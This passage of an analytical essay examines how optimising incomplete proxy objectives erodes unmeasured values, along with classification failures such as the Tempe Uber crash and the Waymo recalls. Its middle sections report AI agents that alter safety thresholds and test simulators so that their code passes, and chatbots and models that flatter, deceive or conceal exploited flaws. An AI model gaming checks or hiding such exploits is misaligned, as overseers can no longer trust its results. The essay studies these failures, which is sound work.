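Other methods aim to recover differences between raters. *PEBS* corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's values from a few of their choices. This addresses the Borda problem more directly, because the model no longer has to treat everyone as the same average person. Prediction for individuals is still imperfect. The best reward models reached 75.9% on a 2026 benchmark of individual users' preferences, cited in *PEBS*.

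All these methods need some trace of the missing feature in the text or in people's choices, so they can't tell Joan from Peter if everyone works from the two identical files. Inferring values from a few choices could help Joan if she made the choices herself and at least one of them gave her the option of company.

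## Predicting what happens to values the objective leaves out

So far the town's software has only ranked residents. Suppose the town now lets it plan the nurses' whole day, including how long each visit lasts, with the objective of completing as many medical tasks as possible. Residents also value the conversation, which the objective leaves out. Joan can miss out on a visit if a ranking overlooks loneliness, but a planner can schedule her visit and still leave no time for company, because the nurse could use that time to change another resident's dressing.

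### Why an unmentioned value falls

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this problem. It represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. A state's true value, *U*, and its cost, *C*, both increase whenever any feature increases. Because resources are limited, only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible. Each feature also has a minimum level.

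The objective is a subset proxy, so it leaves out at least one of these features. It rises when any feature it includes increases. The system starts from the present state and moves through possible states, pushing the objective towards the highest level available. The model makes almost no assumptions about the route the system takes.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor there. The proof takes four steps:

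1. Suppose the process has settled, and conversation is still above its floor.
2. Cut conversation slightly. The objective stays the same, because it doesn't depend on conversation, but the cost goes down.
3. Spend the saving on slightly more medical work. Cost changes smoothly, so some small increase is always affordable.
4. The objective is now higher than before. The process therefore hadn't reached the top, and wouldn't have settled there.

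The same argument applies to every other feature the objective leaves out. The planner can reduce conversation without detecting it, because it only has to find that shorter visits raise the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this needn't be a bad outcome, since the extra medical work may be worth more than the talk it replaced. Their second theorem is about when the outcome must be bad. It requires that, for any level of value *u*, the set of all feasible states worth at least *u*, ignoring the floors for now, is compact, meaning it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than *u*.

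If this holds for every *u*, then for any subset proxy and any unmentioned feature, there is a floor low enough that optimisation ends at or below *u*. Since *u* can be as low as you like, the possible loss has no limit. The converse also holds, so compactness is necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

The argument starts with the feasible states worth at least *u*. By compactness, one of them has the highest score on the objective. If the floor is low enough, the system can beat that score by reducing an unmentioned feature further and using the freed resources to raise features the objective mentions. The resulting state must be worth less than *u*, because every feasible state worth at least *u* has a lower score.

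Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness. The first ten minutes of conversation may be worth a lot and the fiftieth minute very little, and the same is true of medical tasks. A system that keeps moving resources from one to the other will therefore lose more value and gain less with each step.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and quality. In the simulation, true value rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually drops below its starting point whichever two features the designers choose.

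Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and quality start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The system first uses up the spare resources, which raises revenue and quality to about 3.7 each and the total to 19.5. It then trades away diversity and well-being for more revenue and quality. The total peaks at 20, when all four features are at 5, and someone checking the system at that moment would be pleased. The system ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at zero, and a total of 14.1.

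That is a loss only because the total started above 14.1. Unlike in the theorem, the loss here has a limit. A number's square grows as the number moves away from zero in either direction, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

### Where things start and how far they can fall

Neth uses an even smaller example to examine the theorem. Only two features matter, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty, and true value is *x* + *y*. The possible states satisfy

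2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, with *x* and *y* at least 0.

The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the objective is *x* alone, *y* goes to 0 by the first theorem. This leaves 2^*x* ≤ 19, so *x*, and therefore the total, ends at about 4.25 wherever the system started.

| Start (*x*, *y*) | Total at the start | Total when spare resources run out | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
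| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.6 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

The system does harm when it starts from (3, 3) and a little good when it starts from (2, 2). The third column assumes that the system leaves *y* alone until it has used up everything else. Even from (2, 2), it then loses most of the gain, because giving up the last two units of *y* adds only a quarter of a unit of *x*.

The final total depends on the floor for *y* as much as on the start. If *y* couldn't fall below 2, the total would end at 6, and if *y* could fall to −3, the total would end at about 1.3. *x* can never exceed 4.33, however low *y* goes, so lowering the floor soon reduces the total by almost the same amount.

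Neth uses the example to argue that compactness is too weak a condition. Compactness holds in the example, yet a system that starts from (2, 2) improves on the status quo. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and compactness doesn't determine whether it is.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. If value can't fall below zero, then every state that meets the resource constraint is worth at least zero, and those states are unbounded once we ignore the floors. Neth gives an example that uses an S-shaped curve to map every total to a value between 0 and 1. The curve doesn't change which of two states is better, so maximising *x* still leads to the same corner, which is worse than (3, 3). But compactness now fails, so the theorem doesn't predict this outcome.

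Neth proposes two replacements. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every best possible state has at least one feature above its floor that the objective doesn't mention. If optimisation settles, it leaves all the unmentioned features at their floors, so it can't end in a best state. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, only some of whom the objective represents. A fair bargain wouldn't leave all the unrepresented people with nothing.

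*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some unmentioned feature is above its floor now and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. If optimisation then settles, it will leave people worse off than when they started. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for any starting point, while Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where optimisation leaves people worse off, and fails at (2, 2), where it does not.

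Actual Balance is the more useful condition for auditing a system because it applies to a particular feature and requires only a judgement about which states are better than the present one. The town could apply it to conversation with a rough calculation. Suppose a nurse has 300 minutes a day for visits. Each visit includes 40 minutes of medical work, worth 4, and 20 minutes of conversation, worth *t*. The nurse makes five visits, worth 5 × (4 + *t*) in total. Without conversation, the nurse could make seven and a half visits on average, worth 7.5 × 4 = 30.

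If the value of conversation per visit, *t*, is 3, today's total is 35 and the planner will make things worse by reducing it to 30. If *t* is 1, today's total is 25 and the planner will improve it. The totals are equal at *t* = 2. The extra visits would probably go to people who need them less, so 30 is probably too high an estimate, and conversation may be worth protecting even if *t* is somewhat below 2.

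Neth also measures how much is lost in each case. A system can improve on the status quo and still fall far short of the best possible state. From (2, 2), it gains 0.25 over the status quo but ends 2.4 below the best possible state. That 2.4 is the most it would be worth giving up to find out the true value and maximise it instead.

All these results describe where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. A planner that trims visits by one minute a year would eventually satisfy the first theorem if it kept running, but the town would have replaced it long before then.

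### When leaving a value out does little harm

The second step of the proof fails if cutting a feature saves nothing. Being polite takes a nurse no extra time, so the planner gains nothing by reducing politeness. But the planner has no reason to protect politeness either, so it may still suffer if a tight schedule makes the nurses short-tempered.

Sometimes the trade is a good one. In another of Neth's examples, *x* + *y* can be at most 5, true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the objective is *y*. The system drives *x* to zero, but each unit of *x* it gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. If neither can go below zero, true value reaches 10, the highest possible. People may reasonably accept losing a feature they care about, provided they prefer what they get in exchange.

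A high floor limits the damage even when the trade is bad. Some floors are physical. Changing a dressing takes fifteen minutes, and most people will chat while it happens. Others come from rules, which protect a value only as well as they describe it. If the town requires half-hour visits, a nurse will be in Joan's house for that long, but may spend the time filling in forms instead of talking with her.

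Weak optimisation can also keep an omission harmless, as it did early in the recommender example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when a system becomes more capable while its imperfect objective stays the same. The paper imagines a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A less capable agent would struggle to get even one change accepted.

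Marklund and colleagues prove that an imperfect objective can still be useful if something limits how hard the system pursues it. In their model, the limit is a penalty for departing from the best behaviour available to an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or about what people want. Under a fairly mild condition, some combination of objective and penalty does better than that behaviour, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They prove only that such a combination exists, so a developer would still have to find it.

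They also argue that making an objective safe for a very capable system would take more information than anyone could supply. This argument is less secure because their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas someone who knows that one blackout was bad can make a good guess about the next. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups.

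Finally, the missing value may rise with the measured one. If every wound visit brings some company, a planner that increases the number of visits will increase company too. This lasts until the planner finds an easier way to raise its score, such as having residents send in photographs of their wounds. The town can check for this risk in advance by asking whether anyone could complete a medical task without providing company.

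### Proxies that only correlate with the target

A subset proxy includes some of what people care about. A correlated proxy may include none of it. The town might use missed appointments as a sign of isolation, for example, though nobody cares about missed appointments for their own sake. (An objective can also depend on every feature that matters and still trade them off at the wrong rates, a case studied by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*.)

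The danger with a correlated proxy is that the people with the highest scores may be unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the gap between a measure and the goal it stands for. We can write the measure as

*M* = *G* + ξ,

where *G* is the goal and ξ is the error. They prove that the effect of selecting for ever higher values of *M* depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often extreme errors occur.

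Suppose isolation and the error both follow bell curves, are unrelated, and have variances of 3 and 1. Among people with very high scores, about three quarters of the score then reflects real isolation, so raising the cut-off keeps selecting people who are more isolated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to cases where goal and error are related. They also prove that in what they call the benign case, as the cut-off rises, the correlation between score and goal among the people above it shrinks towards zero even though the average level of the goal keeps rising. An auditor who calculated the correlation only among the people selected might reject a measure that was working well.

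Now suppose the booking system occasionally records one missed appointment several hundred times. The top of the list will be mostly people with faulty records, who are no more isolated than anyone else, so a stricter cut-off won't help identify isolated people.

The result can be worse if large errors go with low values of the goal. For example, some residents miss appointments because they are always out with friends. If these residents miss the most appointments, a strict enough cut-off will select the least isolated people in town. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case like this, where the average value of the goal falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises. Their case depends on a particular mathematical relation between goal and error, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not that it is common.

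According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation in general remains useful while extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. The town can check this by investigating the fifty people at the top of its list in person, since the average accuracy over all residents would reveal little about them.

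Competition for resources can also break a correlation. Neth points out that the proof of the first theorem never uses the assumption that people value what the objective measures. Suppose the town cares only about company and uses the number of visits as a proxy. The two may rise together while nurses have time to spare. Once their time is fully booked, the planner can add visits only by making them shorter, and company falls as visits rise.

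### Institutions that get what they measure

In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects this to happen to whole societies. He observes that trial and error works well for goals we can measure quickly. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping him work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder to do this way, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. Machine learning allows far more trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals we can measure quickly and goals we can't.

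One of Christiano's examples is a police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. It does so at first by preventing crime, but may eventually do so by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. People can correct such targets for a while, but he expects the corrections to become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. They would then depend on trial and error too, with measurable targets of their own.

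Carl Shulman objected in the comments on the post that this halfway state would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control altogether. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. They disagree largely about whether people will still be able to recognise the damage and act on it.

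The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason to doubt that they will. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, what people value stays fixed while the system pursues something else. *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024) describes how a measure can replace the value in people's own thinking. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number from an institution, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. Nguyen's examples include a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

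The best-documented case he discusses is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, and some concentrated on serving local minority communities. The ranking formula gave most weight to students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment. A school that kept to a distinctive mission usually fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants. According to Espeland and Sauder, most schools abandoned their missions.

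We would expect this from the first theorem, because schools could use the admissions places and money they spend on a mission to raise their ranking instead. Nguyen distinguishes the schools from their applicants, though. Administrators may have kept their values and given in to pressure, while many applicants seem to have stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and aimed for the highest-ranked school. Removing the pressure might let administrators act on their values again, but it would do less for the applicants.

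Nguyen thinks simple measures can be used well. Someone can count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel any better and change the target if not. He calls this the controlled use of a proxy. Even value capture has benefits, since clear targets are motivating and easy to share. The danger for the town is that its managers keep saying they care about residents' lives while judging every week by the number of tasks completed. Nguyen calls this application capture, and it would keep the managers, who are best placed to notice that conversation had disappeared, from noticing.

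Evidence from recent AI systems is partly consistent with this prediction. Neth mentions chatbots that flatter and deceive people because users like the results, and language models that exploit flaws in coding tasks and conceal it. Marklund and colleagues mention reports from 2026 of agents that modified the tests meant to check their code. In each case, a score rose without a matching improvement in what it was supposed to measure. This is weaker than the theorem's conclusion, because a score can be inflated without any other value falling.

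In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, correctness was missing from the objective but hardly fell as approval rose. The wrong programs became harder to read, so readability looks more like a value that the training traded away. A proper test of the model in a deployed system would require measuring the omitted value, and whatever resource it shares with the objective, before and after optimisation.

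### Questions about a particular value

A team that has found a missing value can use the following questions to predict what will happen to it.

| Question | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Would less of this value free up time, money or space that could raise the objective? | If so, expect it to fall. If not, it may drift in either direction. |
| What would stop it from falling, and does anyone enforce that? | The value will probably settle near this floor. |
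| With the value at its floor, could the system's other benefits still make things better than today? | If not, Actual Balance holds and the system will eventually do harm. |
| How many options can the system try, and how often does it try new ones? | More options and more frequent changes bring the fall sooner. |
| If the value now rises with the objective, is there a cheaper way to raise the objective without it? | If so, the link will probably break once the system finds that way. |
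| Who would notice a fall, and do they judge the system by anything except its score? | If nobody does, the fall will probably continue. |

Most of the answers are bad for conversation in the town. Talking takes up nurses' time, and the only conversation sure to remain is whatever people say to each other while a nurse changes a dressing. If the planner draws up a new schedule every night, it can try hundreds of variations in a year. The main uncertainty is whether the extra medical work would be worth more than the lost conversation.

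The prediction is that visits will shrink towards the time the medical work takes, and that nurses will complete more tasks as visits get shorter. The town can test this by recording the length of a random sample of visits before the planner starts and every month afterwards, and by telephoning some residents to ask whether the nurse stayed to talk. It should also ask a few nurses who don't use the planner to record the length of their visits, since visits may be getting shorter everywhere for other reasons.

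## Examining the categories a system sorts the world into

The planner can count medical tasks because nurses enter a code for each one. The town's list has codes for wound care, medication, blood pressure and "other". A nurse who spends twenty minutes talking with Joan enters "other" or nothing, so the planner can't distinguish the conversation from a delay in traffic. Even if the town rewrote the objective to value company, the planner would have no measure of it to increase. The town may not have chosen these codes, since such lists often come with the software or from a health ministry.

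### What a classification does

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. Ideally, the system sorts things by consistent principles, each thing fits exactly one box, and the boxes cover everything. Bowker and Star found no working system that meets these requirements. Categories, codes and standards for recording data form a classification infrastructure when many other systems come to depend on them.

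Their main example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals and governments use to record illnesses and causes of death. The International Statistical Institute adopted the first version in 1893, and international committees have revised it roughly every ten years since. The World Health Organization took over with the sixth revision in 1948.

People who use a category every day tend to forget that somebody chose it, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with the subject. The original ICD listed about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use.

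A classification can also appear to confirm itself. Bowker and Star give the example of a health system that records only physical signs and offers only physical treatments. Its records will then contain only physical illness. Similarly, if nurses can record only medical tasks, the town could conclude from the data that its residents need nothing else.

Most lists have a residual category such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". Its members may have nothing in common except that the list has no other place for them, yet a system that relies on the codes will treat them alike. The ICD spreads its residual categories throughout the classification and has none at the top level, so that uncertainty doesn't fall too heavily on one disease. This is sensible for statistics, but it could scatter cases of an unrecognised illness across many residual categories.

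A small residual class doesn't prove that the list fits. According to Bowker and Star, doctors have favourite causes of death, and the codes on death certificates often disagree with autopsies. A 1927 manual of simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations. Few doctors would search the manual thoroughly for a task most found boring, so many awkward cases probably ended up under a familiar heading.

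Even a suitable code may go unused. ICD-10 has a code for problems related to living alone, Z60.2. But in 2019, fewer than 2% of people in traditional Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, had a claim with any code from the group that covers social circumstances. A researcher who concluded from this that few of them had social problems would be badly wrong.

### Why a code is hard to change

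The World Health Assembly endorsed ICD-10 in 1990, and countries began using it in 1994. The United States adopted it for death certificates in 1999 but not for hospital bills until October 2015. The Assembly adopted ICD-11 in 2019, and it took effect in 2022.

Much of the delay came from how many systems used the old codes. Hospitals had to change their software and retrain staff, and insurers had to rewrite their payment rules. Revisions also break statistical trends. When American statisticians coded the same deaths under the ninth and tenth revisions, they attributed about 55% more of them to Alzheimer's disease under the tenth and about 30% fewer to influenza and pneumonia.

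People can keep using a category long after they have stopped believing in it. Bowker and Star describe psychoanalysts who reject the biomedical approach of the American psychiatric manual but use its diagnoses because insurers require them. But categories sometimes change under pressure. The same manual stopped listing homosexuality as an illness after gay and lesbian advocates lobbied the American Psychiatric Association.

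### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 350 feet away.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It could assign an object in the first three classes a goal, which was an assumption about where the object was heading. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally have the goal of continuing along it. The software predicted an object's path by combining its goal with its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already found it.

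Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's history and treated the object as new. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software had to rely on the object's goal alone. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they would stay still. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
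|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

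Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was fully in the way. The software then suppressed braking for one second as a precaution against false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

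The software also did not properly account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, because it assigned them no goal. It could still have predicted a crossing from someone's movement if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. Uber's staff knew that people crossed there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, the people supervising them had occasionally met pedestrians mid-block, and their training covered the hazard.

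The categories were only one cause of her death. The car's operator was streaming a television show and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The victim had drugs in her blood that may have impaired her judgement.

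Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That version included several improvements, so the simulation doesn't establish which change would have saved her. But keeping an object's history helps even when the software can't tell what the object is.

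More recent cars can respond to someone crossing in the middle of a block. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old crossing this way in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash as still under investigation. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports preliminary findings that the car detected the child and braked heavily, which greatly reduced its speed.

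### One category for two kinds of bus

In Tempe, the software put one person into several classes. Waymo had a different problem in 2025, when one class covered situations that called for opposite responses. Its cars were designed not to impede "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. It often makes sense to get out of a bus's way, but when a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, other drivers must stay where they are so that children can cross.

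*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a fault in which some cars stopped for a school bus, then determined that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Joan and Peter received the same treatment because their records were identical, but these cars had enough information to treat a school bus differently and had already begun to do so. The shared category then gave them a reason to move. A category can be harmless until another part of the system changes. The rule about priority vehicles predated the fault, which appeared only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended.

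By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way, but the incidents continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin the following January. The car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The board has yet to determine the cause, but in this case the software's query was at least about the right distinction.

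*NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update, according to its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The inquiry is still open and the regulator has not found fault, but the shared category may not have been the only problem.

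That month, California's motor vehicle department determined that Waymo's cars were an "imminent hazard" on freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also cited a car that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then issued two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). In both situations, cones or a police officer temporarily override the usual meaning of a lane. We can't tell from the cars' behaviour alone whether they failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and planned badly.

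### ImageNet's categories for people

Too many categories can also do harm, if a system has to guess at things its inputs don't show. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures released in 2009, helped start modern image recognition. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid people online to check which pictures matched. WordNet includes thousands of nouns for people, many of them insults or descriptions of character, and these became categories for photographs of strangers.

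In their 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen drew attention to ImageNet labels such as "loser" and "kleptomaniac". ImageNet's own team was auditing the same categories at the time, and Yang, Qinami and colleagues reported the results in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020). The team judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people unsafe because the word was offensive, either in itself or in some contexts. Removing those categories took out 600,040 images.

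The team then asked people how easily each of the other 1,239 categories brought a picture to mind. Only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5, fewer than 6% of the original total. A photograph can show that someone is playing a violin but not that they are a philanthropist. A model trained on labels like "philanthropist" therefore has to rely on the clothes, faces and backgrounds that happen to appear with them.

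The direct effect on later models was probably smaller than these counts suggest, because most researchers used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were for people: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. The audit is more useful as a warning about inheriting lists made for another purpose. WordNet's compilers were recording how English words relate to each other, and had no reason to consider whether a word was fair to apply to someone in a photograph.

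### A hazard list for language models

Developers of language models also use shared lists, particularly for testing safety. One prominent list comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its benchmark has more than 24,000 test prompts per language and is meant to guide developers, buyers and policymakers. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists twelve categories of hazard. Four cover crimes: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. Seven more cover weapons that kill indiscriminately, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, sexual content, privacy, and intellectual property. The last covers specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

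An auditor can start from interests instead of hazards to find what such a list leaves out. The table lists six interests and the nearest category to each.

| Interest | Nearest category | What may still fall outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' freedom from suffering | Violent crimes, if these include illegal cruelty | Suffering that the law permits, such as close confinement on farms |
| A user's ties with other people | Suicide and self-harm, in extreme cases | Growing dependence on a chatbot for company |
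| The natural environment | Non-violent crimes, if the damage is illegal | Legal damage |
| People affected by a decision who never use the system | Privacy, defamation or hate, in some cases | The loss of Joan's visit |
| Future generations | Indiscriminate weapons | Slow harms, such as the exhaustion of a water supply |
| A user's ability to judge for themselves | Specialised advice, on four subjects | Flattery about anything else |

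Several of these gaps follow from the list's purpose. The taxonomy concentrates on activities that are illegal in most places, according to The AI Alliance, so it leaves out harms that the law doesn't cover. If a farmer asks a chatbot how to fit more hens into a shed without breaking the rules, none of the twelve categories clearly applies.

Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that the benchmark covers hazards that come from users or affect them. Joan doesn't use the town's planner, and the managers who do mean her no harm, so the benchmark doesn't cover her lost visit. This limit is reasonable for a product-safety test, but a buyer could easily mistake a good result for evidence that a system treats everyone well.

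The meaning of a category can also change as other companies adopt it. Meta's Llama Guard, which screens chatbot conversations using categories from an MLCommons list, includes illegal violence towards animals under violent crimes. Akka's *Hazard reference*, the documentation for another company's testing tool, describes violent crimes as physical harm to people. Someone who reads only that a model passed the tests for violent crimes can't tell whether any of them involved an animal.

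A model may still consider animals' interests when the standard list has no category for them, since models learn about animals from a great deal of ordinary writing. A separate test, AnimalHarmBench, measures how models discuss harm to animals. But a developer who relies only on the standard list will get the same score whether its model handles the farmer's question thoughtfully or carelessly.

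### Why keep shared categories?

Without shared categories, nobody can count harms or compare them across places. If every town described lonely residents in its own words, a health ministry couldn't work out how many there were or whether visits helped. The study of American care-management software by Obermeyer and colleagues, described earlier, compared patients by recorded race and number of chronic conditions. Without those records the researchers could not have measured the gap, so removing a category can hide an injustice as effectively as leaving one out.

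Bowker and Star describe nurses who wanted more classification of their work. Hospitals usually included nursing in the price of a room, so much of what nurses did never appeared in medical records. A group at the University of Iowa produced a list of 336 nursing interventions, from giving pain relief through the spine to helping patients cough. The list also included preparing people for grief or surgery, and even humour. The group wanted to make such work visible and measure what it achieved.

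The nurses also saw the risks. A hospital that can count tasks can time them, set limits on them or give them to cheaper staff. If the town introduced a code for conversation, the planner could protect time for it, but a manager could also decide that four minutes was enough. Vague categories leave a nurse some freedom to judge what a patient needs.

Another defence of current systems is that some developers now train models on principles and the reasons for them, not just on lists, which might help a model recognise a harm that nobody listed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with older versions of its model Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's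 constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results on separate audits. This is good evidence that models can learn more from reasons than from examples, and it makes a missing category in the training data less worrying than it would be for the town's planner. However, the experiments measured whether a model misbehaved. They did not test whether it noticed an interest that nobody had named, and a model that refused to deceive anyone could still overlook the hens.

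Developers also need categories to check whether the training worked. Even MORPH-1K, which lets models answer in their own words, takes its themes from the fixed list in Moral Foundations Theory. If the people who write the principles and the people who write the tests share a blind spot, a model may inherit it and still pass the tests.

*Unsupervised by any other name* (Bechmann and Bowker, 2019) points out that even when developers let a model find its own patterns, people still make classifying decisions when they collect data, clean them and train the model. Using Facebook data for a study, for example, divides society into users and non-users. A cleaning rule that discards readings outside a permitted range removes anomalies before anyone can examine them. These decisions are harder to audit than a list of codes because nobody has written them down as categories.

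### Auditing the categories

The town should start by listing every category its system uses, including those in forms, instructions to labellers and software settings. For each one, it should record who created it, for what purpose, and what the system does with cases that receive it. The last item matters most because a neutral-sounding label can hide an important assumption. In Tempe, the system assumed that objects labelled "other" would not move. The list should also include broad groups such as "priority vehicles", which may appear only in the code.

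The town should then examine a random sample of the cases in the residual class. If one kind of case makes up 5% of that class, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, because 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. Someone has to ask the nurses what happened on those 60 visits, because the codes won't show it. The town should also sample its most frequently used code, where busy staff may be putting cases that don't fit anywhere.

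The town can learn more from the size of the residual class by calculating it separately for different groups. Suppose nurses code 6% of all visits as "other" but 25% of visits to people who live alone. The list then fits the work with those residents much less well, which the overall figure of 6% would not show.

To examine a language model's hazard categories, an auditor can collect a hundred complaints and reports of harm, including some from people who never used the system, and have two people independently assign each one to a category. The auditor should look closely at the reports that neither person can place. Reports they place differently may indicate that a category is unclear.

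Next, the town should look for cases that share a code but deserve different treatment. Nurses can often name some immediately, especially if the auditor asks when they last ignored the schedule and why. Joan and Peter may both have "wound care" visits of the same length, but the nurse is the only person Joan will speak to that week. The auditor should then check whether anything else in the record distinguishes the two cases. If so, the planner may need only a new rule, as Waymo's cars did. Otherwise, the town needs to collect more information before any rule can help.

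The reverse test changes the code of a single case. The auditor can recode a resident from "wound care" to "medication", leave everything else the same, and check what information the planner discards. If it discards her history of missed appointments and treats her as a new patient, it has a version of the fault in the Tempe car.

Finally, the town should find out which people and systems would have to change if a code changed. It can search for every form, report and program that uses the code, then ask the owner of each what would break. Splitting "other" into "conversation" and "other" might affect the nurses' tablets, the planner, the ministry's annual statistics and the company that handles payments. Nurses would need training, and the planner would have little data on conversation to learn from at first, because past visits would not have the new code.

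This exercise may show that the change is easier than people assumed. Because the two new codes add up to the old one, software can combine them for the ministry and the payment company, neither of which needs to change anything. A code that cuts across the old categories is harder to introduce, because adding up the new figures won't recover the earlier ones. In that case, nurses could use both lists for a few months, as American statisticians did with the two revisions of the ICD, so that the town can tell a real change in its residents from a change in the codes.

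## Deciding whether to add a feature, withhold it or ask a person

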